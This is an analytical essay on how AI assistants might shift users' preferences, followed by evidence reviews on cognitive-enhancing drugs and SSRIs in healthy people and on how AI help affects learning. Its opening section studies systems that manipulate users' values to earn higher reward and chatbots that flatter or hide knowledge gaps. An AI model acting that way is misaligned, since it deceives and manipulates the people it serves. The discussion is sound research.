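Somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose a woman pays £140 a month into her pension and a nudge would raise this to £200. She cares much less about her retired self than about her present one. Her idealized self will welcome the nudge if that is irrational, but may not if it is merely her preference. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational, and Pettigrew thinks the nudger should nearly always go by the woman's own view. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic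 nudges*, has a more basic objection. Behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options, so there may be no true preferences to uncover by removing the errors.

Using people's reflection to judge help is also circular when the help has changed the values they reflect with. If both of the later songwriters had every relevant fact and time to think, the one who had lessons would endorse the lessons because she now loves craft, and the other would endorse the finished songs because she now thinks as a performer. More thought would not settle the disagreement, since neither has made a mistake that it would correct.

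Some liberal philosophers add that people must endorse how they came by their values. Pettigrew replies that a man whom the government nudged into parenthood may endorse the nudge too. He thinks the nudge is wrong because governments, and perhaps any actor with great power over people's lives, should not shape what citizens want. He compares it to party propaganda in schools. The same worry seems reasonable about a company whose assistant talks to a large part of the population, even if its users later endorse its influence.

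Reflection is still useful because it exposes the false beliefs and passing moods behind many bad decisions. But if several sets of values would each hold up under reflection, a person can't use reflection to choose between them.

### What an optimizer gains

So far the assistant has had no stake in what the songwriter wants, but training can give it one. Carroll and colleagues show this with a variation on the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent learning from rewards. In the standard model, the agent's actions change the state of the world, *s*, and a fixed reward function scores each action, *a*. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

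Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate what happens. Actions can now change θ as well as *s*, and the same action can get different scores depending on θ. If each step counts as the person judges it at the time, the total is

R(θ₀; s₀, a₀) + R(θ₁; s₁, a₁) + R(θ₂; s₂, a₂) + …

This is close to what recommendation systems do when they learn from clicks. The agent can raise the total by serving the person's present preferences, but it can also do so by changing θ to a value that gives higher scores.

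In the paper's simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them, so the system loses 100 points for the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives the system 100 points for each later one. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him the theories scores the same in total after two steps and more from the third onwards.

The songwriter's assistant can gain in a subtler way, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose that in any month the assistant has a 90% chance of writing a song she likes, but only a 60% chance of giving a lesson that works, and that failures score nothing. In the first month she judges by her present values, so lessons score 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 on average and finished songs score 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. She is right to prefer lessons, even allowing for failures. Suppose her values then shift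 as in the table. From the second month, lessons score 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and finished songs score 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Over a year, lessons total 64.2 and finished songs 93.6. An assistant trained to maximize her satisfaction over the year would therefore learn to turn her into a performer, even if nobody intended it, and her average satisfaction would be lower than with lessons only in the first month.

Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. They prove that if the person can be more satisfied on average after the change than the system could ever make them without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy brings the change about. This is because the loss from changing the person occurs once, while the gain recurs at every step.

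Shortening the planning period would prevent only some harmful influence. An assistant that planned only one month ahead would give the songwriter lessons, but other harmful influence works immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead always chooses it. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight rules for choosing which states of mind should count, including close relatives of those above:

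| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores everything earlier selves objected to |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in old values or make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts | The selves who would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
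| Constrained | The person at each moment, with no influence on their values allowed | Often leaves the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person now, ignoring the future | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One state of mind taken to be correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

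The final rule resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A model can do well in these comparisons with answers that flatter the reader or hide gaps in its knowledge.

The initial rule can leave a person unhappy, although it looks safe because it ignores any change in him. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him for the rest of his life, however unhappy he was.

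Their own proposal, the last in the table, allows a policy only if every self the person could become would find it at least as good as having no AI. This is extremely cautious. The version of the songwriter who has had a year of finished songs gives lessons a 4. If she gives carrying on without help a 5, the rule forbids the lessons, even though she will never exist if the assistant teaches. Kanwal and Tran object that in practice the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues admit this, and they doubt that any definitive rule exists. They take some comfort that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

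### Asking what people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a famous and ambitious version of the privileged rule. Yudkowsky did not trust programmers to write down the right moral principles for a superintelligent machine. He proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, and then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

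In a simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does not help him, because he would ask for box B if he knew. Yudkowsky realized that most cases are harder, and he named three ways extrapolating a person's wishes can go badly. "Spread" means that Fred's future wishes are unpredictable. "Muddle" means that they contradict each other, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

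The extrapolation need not produce a single answer. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game could die out completely. There is no obvious reason why thinking faster would make their wishes more alike. Extrapolating what the songwriter would want "if she knew more" can also give different answers, depending on whether she learns about harmony or performing first.

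Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He wrote that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different end points, each consistent by its own standards, and that where the future is unpredictable, the machine should keep options open and wait for people to decide. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later described the idea as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species, which allows for more than one equilibrium. These replies make the proposal safer, but they also mean it may give no guidance in cases like the songwriter's.

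*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains why. Some preferences change because a person learns facts or thinks harder, and in those cases it makes sense to ask what a better-informed person would want. Others change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformation, and the new preferences are no more informed than the old ones. Fred's change of mind about the boxes is the first kind, and either of the songwriter's changes may be the second.

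Two of Yudkowsky's cautions apply well to an ordinary assistant, although he was writing about something far more powerful. He thought a friend should not extrapolate what Fred wants beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and should accept Fred's answer if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He also thought that distant future selves should have more power to stop things than to start them. A good chance that people will one day treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand is a reason not to destroy all the cheesecake, but not a reason to fill their lives with it. Similarly, a guess about who the songwriter might become is a fairly good reason not to let her lose the ability to write, but a poor reason to push her towards performing.

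### Judging the change instead of the result

If neither a person's earlier self nor their later self has the authority to judge the outcome, it may be better to judge how the change came about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for a new field to study preference change. It separates permissible changes from manipulation and draws attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences should change.

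Kanwal and Tran go further and propose constraints on any system that tries to improve a person's well-being:

- It should not set a person's short-term wants against their goals, identity and values.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back.
- It should shift their preferences only so far, and only so fast, compared with a baseline such as no AI or a human tutor.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
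- The less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran's requirement that the person endorse what happened has the problem described above. They ask the person as they are at the end, so both of the later songwriters would pass.

The limit on influence does separate lessons from finished songs. If the shift is the sum of the changes in her two scores, lessons move her from 8 and 5 to 9 and 4, a shift of 2. Finished songs move her to 4 and 9, a shift of 8. A limit of 5 would allow the lessons and forbid the finished songs. But the limit ignores whether a change is good. It would also stop an assistant from teaching the songwriter once she had come to prefer finished songs, because moving her from 4 and 9 to 9 and 4 is a shift of 10. Kanwal and Tran recognize that a baseline of no intervention works badly for people whose present preferences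 reflect addiction or discrimination, and they do not claim that their list is uniquely correct.

The rule about beliefs seems the strongest of the five, because breaking it is wrong whatever the songwriter comes to value. If she gives up writing because the assistant let her believe she had no talent, that is wrong even if she is happy. Keeping options open is nearly as good. She can take lessons for a year and still ask for finished songs later, while a year without practice may make writing harder to take up again.

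Other recent work tries to identify bad changes in practice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, depending on what caused them. Someone's later answers deserve more weight if they reflect more careful thought about the information. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses Carroll's model and Kanwal and Tran's proposal, and warns that personalized assistants often treat a user's current preferences as a fixed target. It also describes a feedback loop in which a system's recommendations end up in its own training data, so people's choices become more alike and the system serves them worse.

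*Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes instructions for spotting distorted values in real conversations. Signs of distortion include users saying that the AI talked them into a moral position, or resenting that they let it judge for them. A new position that fits the user's deeper commitments is a sign of legitimate development. A change counts as distortion only if the user links their regret or discomfort to the AI. This rule avoids blaming the AI for every change in a user's values, but it misses influence that the user doesn't regret or feel uneasy about. It would miss both of the later songwriters, who have no regrets.

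An assistant has an advantage over a government designing nudges because it can ask the person it is helping. It can tell the songwriter that getting finished songs from it may make her less interested in writing, and ask whether she would mind. Her answer is most useful before the first song, because after a year the songs will already have changed what she wants.

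## What cognitive and mood drugs do for healthy people

Philosophers on both sides of the enhancement debate mostly argue about drugs that work. The drugs healthy people can get do much less, but demand for them is growing. *Beyond attention* (Kappes, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) cites a global survey in which 14% of people said they had used drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to think better, up from 5% in 2015.

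Much of the research on healthy adults concerns three drugs. Modafinil treats narcolepsy. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, and dextroamphetamine are stimulants that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

### Small gains on laboratory tests

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies in which rested, healthy adults took modafinil, methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or a placebo and then did mental tests. Because the tests were scored differently, every result was converted into a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the drug and placebo groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. The difference was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate. It was also 0.21 for dextroamphetamine, but results varied so much across its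 studies that the true figure could be zero.

If scores follow a bell curve, modafinil's effect of 0.12 moves the average user from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. That equals 1.8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, like IQ, although most of these tests measure something much narrower than IQ. A random person on modafinil would outscore a random person on placebo about 53 times in 100. Methylphenidate's effect of 0.21 moves the average user to about the 58th percentile, a gain of roughly 3 points on the same scale.

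A separate meta-analysis, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), pooled 19 single-dose trials and found an average benefit of 0.10 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on an IQ-style scale. The effect did not differ significantly between doses of 100 and 200 milligrams, or between mental functions.

Roberts and colleagues also give results for each function. An asterisk marks the effects that were statistically significant:

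| Mental function | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Holding back a response | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating what one holds in mind | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | Only one study |

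Methylphenidate's effect on recall is the most promising result. It would move the average user to about the 67th percentile, but it is based on only four studies. Modafinil's effect on updating is less reliable. When researchers test many functions, one may look significant by chance, and removing individual findings could change this result.

The large figures for dextroamphetamine come from two or three studies each and are too uncertain to mean much. Roberts and colleagues tested for the absence of a meaningful effect, and the result for this drug was inconclusive. They therefore go too far in concluding that it does not improve cognition and that researchers can probably stop studying it for this purpose. The same test did show that modafinil's overall effect is below 0.2, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

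The true effects may be smaller still. Another 22 papers lacked usable figures, and many of them reported that the drugs did nothing.

Other trials also found benefits on only some measures. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which 48 men took a placebo on one day and either methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another. Only three of the 45 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Men on methylphenidate felt less tired, and a day later they remembered about 21 of 72 words, compared with 14 on placebo. Caffeine made reactions faster. Modafinil had no significant effect on any measure. *Study: Ritalin improves numeric memory but not overall cognition in non-ADHD adults* (Setionago, 2025) describes a trial in which 25 people took a low dose of methylphenidate and did better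 on a test of memory for numbers but not on the other tests.

### Exams, hard problems and chess

In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) tested the drug's effect on exam grades, which are closer to what students want to improve than memory for lists of words. They had 75 students study four short texts for 35 minutes and sit an exam on them the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of ten, respectively, and the differences were not significant.

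The paper's title overstates what its data show. With about 25 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, and both drug groups scored slightly higher than the placebo group. The trial still makes a dramatic benefit unlikely.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) looked at harder problems. In each one, 40 adults saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to find the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. Such problems are difficult because the number of possible combinations grows very fast as items are added. Fitting errands into a day or purchases into a budget can be difficult for the same reason. On each of four days, the participants took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, then tried eight problems twice each.

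Participants found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference to how often they did. The two stimulants made them try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones on placebo. On either stimulant, they also moved items in and out of the set six or seven more times. But on all three drugs, each move added less value, and the sets they submitted were worth slightly less. Their first complete attempt was also further from the best answer, which suggests they searched less systematically.

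The trial's registration, *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), listed accuracy as the main outcome, and the drugs did not reliably change it. The finding about worse effort comes from further analysis of a small group and needs replication, but it is a useful warning to anyone who judges a drug by how hard they work while taking it.

Extra motivation can still be useful. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* cites research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as maths exercises. Someone who keeps putting off a tax return may need motivation to start more than greater mental ability.

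In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 male chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo and had them play 15-minute games against a computer program matched to their strength. Players thought for longer on all three substances, so they ran out of time more often. None of the substances improved results across all 3,059 games, but modafinil and methylphenidate improved them when the researchers excluded games lost on time.

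ECNP's press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017) compares the adjusted gain to having the white pieces in every game, or to rising from about 5,000th in the world to 3,500th. But the adjustment excludes games lost on time, and the drugs caused some of those losses, so the adjusted result leaves out part of the drugs' harm. It may apply to a player with plenty of time, but a player in a 15-minute game should expect no benefit.

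In *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, Mihailov and Savulescu (2018) add that the players were amateurs. They suggest the drugs stopped players from moving too quickly rather than making them think more deeply. Professionals already know how to use their time, so they would probably gain less. Savulescu has long defended enhancement, which makes his doubts about these drugs more persuasive.

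### Weaker performers and tired people

A drug can help some people and harm others even when its average effect is small. Mihailov and Savulescu describe studies in which methylphenidate improved working memory in people whose working memory was poor to begin with and impaired it in people whose working memory was good. A common explanation is that the brain works best with a moderate amount of dopamine, so a drug that raises dopamine helps people who have too little and hurts people who already have enough.

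Bowman and colleagues similarly found that people who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. Luck alone would narrow the gap between good and bad performers on another day, but it would not reverse it. It is puzzling that people who did relatively well on methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine tended to do relatively badly on the other, since the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. Sambeth and colleagues found no sign that students with weaker working memory gained more in the exam. The pattern is plausible, but nobody can yet use it to predict what a pill will do for a particular person.

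Tiredness is a better guide to whether a stimulant will help. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not. The drugs' effects looked much like those of longer sleep. Taking stimulants was associated with better school grades in children who had ADHD or slept too little. In other children, it was associated with faster reactions on one test but not with better grades.

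The researchers did not assign the children to take stimulants, so other differences between the families may explain some of the results. The children were also only 8 to 11 years old, so the results may not apply to adults, though the researchers found similar brain changes when they gave methylphenidate to five healthy adults. If they are right, a stimulant gives a tired person some of the benefits of a good night's sleep but does little for someone who is already rested.

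Trials with sleepy adults support this. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, 11 student pilots stayed awake for 24 hours. Modafinil kept them more alert at two and four in the morning, and some consistently benefited more than others. But according to *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*, repeated doses of modafinil do not stop performance from getting worse when people stay awake for a long time.

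### Sleep, caffeine and exercise

Research cited by Mihailov and Savulescu found that naps maintain performance during sleep loss better than modafinil or amphetamine. Someone considering modafinil because they sleep five hours a night therefore has good reason to try naps first. A drug makes more sense for people who cannot nap when they need to, such as pilots during a flight.

Caffeine also helps tired people. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis of studies of military personnel, reports an effect size of 0.54 on complex mental tasks during sleep loss. This would move the average person to about the 71st percentile of equally tired people who had no caffeine. The figure can't be fairly compared with modafinil's 0.12, which comes from rested people.

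The trials do not show that prescription drugs work better than coffee for rested people. In the chess trial, modafinil and methylphenidate produced significant adjusted gains and caffeine did not, but this does not show that the prescription drugs worked better than caffeine. Mihailov and Savulescu read the same results as showing that caffeine was about as good. In Repantis and colleagues' trial, caffeine improved attention and methylphenidate improved memory. Coffee is also legal and cheap, and most adults already know how it affects them.

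Exercise is harder to compare with these drugs because none of the drug trials had an exercise group. *Therapeutic approaches for improving cognitive function in the aging brain* lists exercise among the non-drug methods that may help older people's thinking, including people with cognitive impairment. We can't conclude from this whether a run would help a healthy thirty-year-old woman more than a pill would. But she has other good reasons to run that have no equivalent for modafinil.

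### Feeling sharper

Many users are sure that these drugs work, but the evidence is uncertain, as *Benefits and Harms of 'Smart Drugs' (Nootropics) in Healthy Individuals* points out. Users may be so confident partly because the drugs change how people feel more reliably than how well they think. In Batistela, Bueno and colleagues' *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (2016), the drug had no effect on mental performance but made participants feel better. Kay and colleagues cite earlier evidence that high performers can believe a stimulant has helped them when it has not. The review *Sleep deprivation* warns that repeated doses of modafinil during long periods without sleep can make people overconfident in their abilities.

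Believing in a pill can also help someone do better. Researchers give the comparison group a placebo so that both groups have the same expectations. But a stimulant can raise the heart rate and make people feel more energetic, so some participants may guess what they took. If so, expectation could explain part of the small effects above. Outside a trial, a user gets the drug's effect plus the effect of believing in it, which together may be worth more than 1.8 points. They could get the effect of belief from anything they believed in as strongly.

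When someone tells an assistant that modafinil transformed their work, that is good evidence of how they felt. To find out whether their work improved, they could compare what they finished on days with and without the drug, ideally by having a colleague judge it without knowing which days were which.

### Side effects and dependence

Single doses have caused few serious problems in trials, which usually exclude people with heart or psychiatric conditions. Repantis and colleagues report that participants tolerated the three substances they tested well. Sambeth and colleagues found that methylphenidate affected heart rate and blood pressure, as they expected. Four of Kappes and colleagues' 156 participants dropped out because of nausea, one on methylphenidate and three on atomoxetine, another ADHD drug.

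The greater worry is continued use. Roberts and colleagues warn that methylphenidate has a high potential for abuse and that an overdose can cause delirium, paranoia and seizures. They think modafinil is less risky in both respects. But the evidence on modafinil is not entirely clear. The review *Sleep deprivation* states that long-term use does not lead to dependence but also mentions a potential for abuse.

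*Safety of Stimulants Across Patient Populations* (Oliva, Prudente and colleagues, 2025) pooled 93 trials in patients and found more adverse events with stimulants than with placebo. It calls for longer studies of the risk of misuse. Unlike a healthy student who buys pills from a friend, patients also benefit from having a disorder treated and usually have a doctor monitoring them.

Roberts and colleagues found enough data to analyse only single doses, so their results cannot show whether a small benefit would last through a term of daily use, or whether people would come to need the drug just to work as well as before.

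### Antidepressants in people without depression

The evidence about mood is weaker, and it gives little support to the idea that a pill can make healthy people happier. Most of it concerns selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common type of antidepressant. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* (2012), Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues gave an SSRI or a placebo for four weeks to 80 healthy people who had a parent or sibling with a history of depression. The drug did not significantly change their depressive symptoms or their neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and low mood. It seemed to make them slightly more agreeable, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of traits tested.

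The participants already had almost no depressive symptoms, so a depression scale could hardly have shown improvement. A scale that also measured joy or contentment would have been a fairer test. Knorr and colleagues describe an earlier four-week trial with 51 healthy people, in which another SSRI reduced negative feelings and made people more sociable. Still, they conclude from previous research that SSRIs do not seem to affect mood in healthy people, and *Do Antidepressants Cure or Create Abnormal Brain States?* takes the same view.

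SSRIs may change how healthy people respond to feedback. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (2023), Langley, Armand and colleagues gave volunteers an SSRI or a placebo for at least three weeks. According to a summary in *SSRIs*, the volunteers on the drug responded less to feedback in two learning tasks. The summary suggests that this could explain emotional blunting, the flatness that some patients describe. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* reports a similar trial in which the drug made people learn less from punishment. But *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* reports that SSRIs made healthy people process rewards more positively, which might improve their mood later. Researchers have not reconciled these results, and laboratory learning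 tasks reveal little about whether people still enjoy time with their children.

Even in patients, the cause of blunting is uncertain. *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* describes one study in which most patients blamed their medication. In another, with 669 patients, blunting was more common among those with more remaining symptoms of depression, so it may partly be a lingering effect of the illness.

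If the man who lost his brother is simply sad, these trials give him little reason to expect an antidepressant to make his evenings happier. The drug might also make talking to his sister less enjoyable. If he is clinically depressed, these trials do not apply to him because they studied healthy people, and he should ask a doctor about treatment.

### Is a mood from a drug one's own?

Some people change a great deal on antidepressants, and philosophers disagree about whether the changed personality is really theirs. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer started the argument in 1993 with *Listening to Prozac*. A patient he called Tess recovered from depression on Prozac and also became more confident and sociable than she had ever been. When she stopped taking it and her old manner returned, she told him she was not herself. This unsettled Kramer, because she had had that old manner for nearly all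 her life. He coined the phrase "cosmetic psychopharmacology" for using such drugs to change the personality of people who are not ill.

Carl Elliott, a philosopher and physician, objects that even if a drug gives someone a better personality, it may not be their own. He also imagines a middle-aged accountant in the suburbs who wonders whether this is all there is to life. Elliott thinks the man may have noticed something true about how he lives, which a drug could hide if a psychiatrist treated him for low mood.

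The philosopher David DeGrazia replies that Elliott treats the self as something fixed that people can only discover or betray. He thinks people partly create themselves. In his view, if a shy woman wants to be more outgoing, and that wish reflects her own values and nobody has pressured or misled her, then her new confidence is her own whether it came from Prozac or years of therapy.

DeGrazia seems right about ownership. Few people would tell a shy man who took acting classes that his confidence was fake, and it is hard to see why a pill must be different. But this does not resolve Elliott's example of the accountant. If the accountant freely chose to stop caring about his doubts, his contentment would be his own, but he might have lost his best reason to change his life. This is close to Kass's point that a feeling should fit the facts.

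Patients' reports do not settle the matter. *Behavioral and emotional adverse events of drugs* describes interviews with 38 people who took SSRIs for depression or anxiety. Some had trouble with work or money because they had stopped caring, and some felt that they were covering up who they really were. Tess felt the opposite. DeGrazia can accept both reports, since his view depends on whether people identify with the change. But a drug that changes someone's values could also change their opinion of the drug, just as a year of finishing songs would change the songwriter's opinion. It would help people to write down which traits they want to keep before taking the drug, and to ask a friend later whether they still have them.

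### Evidence about a whole life

A memory test cannot show whether a drug makes a life better. Kappes and colleagues tested whether methylphenidate affects cheating, which is closer to character. Participants rolled a die 25 times in private and reported the results, and each winning roll was worth £1 if the computer picked that game for payment. Nobody could check an individual roll, but an honest group should report wins about half the time. People on methylphenidate cheated less than people on placebo, and the researchers found no sign that mood or attention explained the difference. One dose and one game cannot show that the drug makes anyone an honest person, but the result suggests that a drug taken for concentration can affect traits people were not thinking about, and other such effects might be unwelcome.

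A better trial would follow people for at least several months of ordinary use and record what work they finish, how they sleep and how much time they spend with friends. Researchers should add VanderWeele's questionnaire and report each domain separately, because a combined score could hide losses at home behind gains at work. They should also ask the people who live with the participants, since someone who has stopped caring may not notice it. To compare the drug with a realistic alternative, they could help another group sleep or exercise more. They should check on everyone again some months after treatment ends.

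Such a trial would need about 1,100 people taking the drug and as many taking a placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12. Fewer would be enough if everyone took both in turn, as in many of the trials above, but that design works badly when a drug may change someone's friendships or career.

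## What AI help does to thinking, skill and mood

An AI assistant can do a person's work for them, which a stimulant cannot, so researchers who test assistants need to measure what people can do once the help is gone. Drug trials seldom measure this. Researchers should also measure how well people perform with the assistant and how they feel, because a person can gain on one measure and lose on another. A songwriter who has an assistant finish her songs for a year could perform better material than she could have written, enjoy it, and become worse at writing. She would notice both gains, but she wouldn't learn what had happened to her writing until she tried to write without the assistant.

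### Practice with answers and practice with hints

In the best-known experiment on learning, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey who were practising maths. Knowledge at Wharton describes three groups. One had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only its usual materials, such as the textbook. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the group without AI, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On a later test, which everyone took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than the group that had practised without it. GPT Tutor prevented most of that loss, but its users did no better on the test than the group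 without AI.

According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most of the GPT Base students simply asked for the answer, and the answer was right only 51% of the time. They were often copying mistakes, so an optimist could blame the harm on the model's errors and expect a more accurate model to do none.

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues at Harvard had 194 physics undergraduates study one topic with an AI tutor and another in a class where students work on problems together and experienced instructors give feedback, over two consecutive weeks. According to *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, the students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged. KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the same feedback notes he planned to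 use in class and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

The Turkish and Harvard results are compatible. Bastani's team compared practising with and without AI, while Kestin's team compared two ways of teaching new material. Kestin's AI tutor also made students do much of the work. His trial covered only two topics and tested students soon after they had studied them, so it doesn't show what they remembered at the end of term.

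### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accurate answers would remove the harm. The researchers ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults and gave GPT-5 the solution to each problem in advance. One group worked through a series of problems with the AI available. Then the researchers removed it without warning and set three more problems. A comparison group did all the same problems without AI. Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right.

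In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the experiment was flawed because Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying. As a result, the comparison group lost about a quarter of its members, while the AI group lost only 3%.

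The second experiment fixed this by using easy problems to screen people before anyone had AI. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, with 168 people in the final analysis. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the last questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

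The best estimates are a loss of 6 percentage points on fractions and 13 on reading. Part of the gap on fractions may come from missed practice, because the comparison group had just worked through 11 problems on its own. Practice is a less likely explanation for the reading gap, since five questions are unlikely to improve anyone's reading much. People seem to have tried less hard on the reading test. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary work feels slow after instant answers, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of.

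They also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI:

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Correct answers without it | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, with no AI available | – | 77% | 7% |

These figures suggest that asking for answers does the harm, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed to begin with. In the last two rows, neither group used AI, yet people who had access to it but ignored it did much better than those who never had access. They were probably keener or more able already, even though the easy screening problems had shown no significant difference. Some of the people who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested from the start.

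Other studies from 2026 had mixed results. In the randomized experiment *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI and then lost it did no worse than people who had never had it. Less educated participants did modestly better, while the gain for more educated participants was 0.07 standard deviations and not significant. The follow-up came straight after the main task and did not test the same skills on a new task, so it provides little evidence about learning.

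In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. People chose whether to ask, so the AI may not have caused the gap. But the scores people got with AI consistently overestimated what they could do alone, so judging progress by assisted work can be misleading.

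*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews similar experiments. In one by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library than programmers without it. In another, by Karny and colleagues, AI helped people while they had it and left no detectable gain or loss afterwards.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that students finished problems faster and learned less from them. The analysis relies on differences in how easily AI could do each problem and whether someone was supervising the student, rather than on assigning students to use AI. That makes it weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but it covers years of ordinary schoolwork and agrees with the Turkish results.

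### Losing a skill already learned

AI help could weaken skills that experienced professionals already have, as well as keep students who copy answers from gaining them. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared more than 1,400 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these before and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true drop could be minor or very serious.

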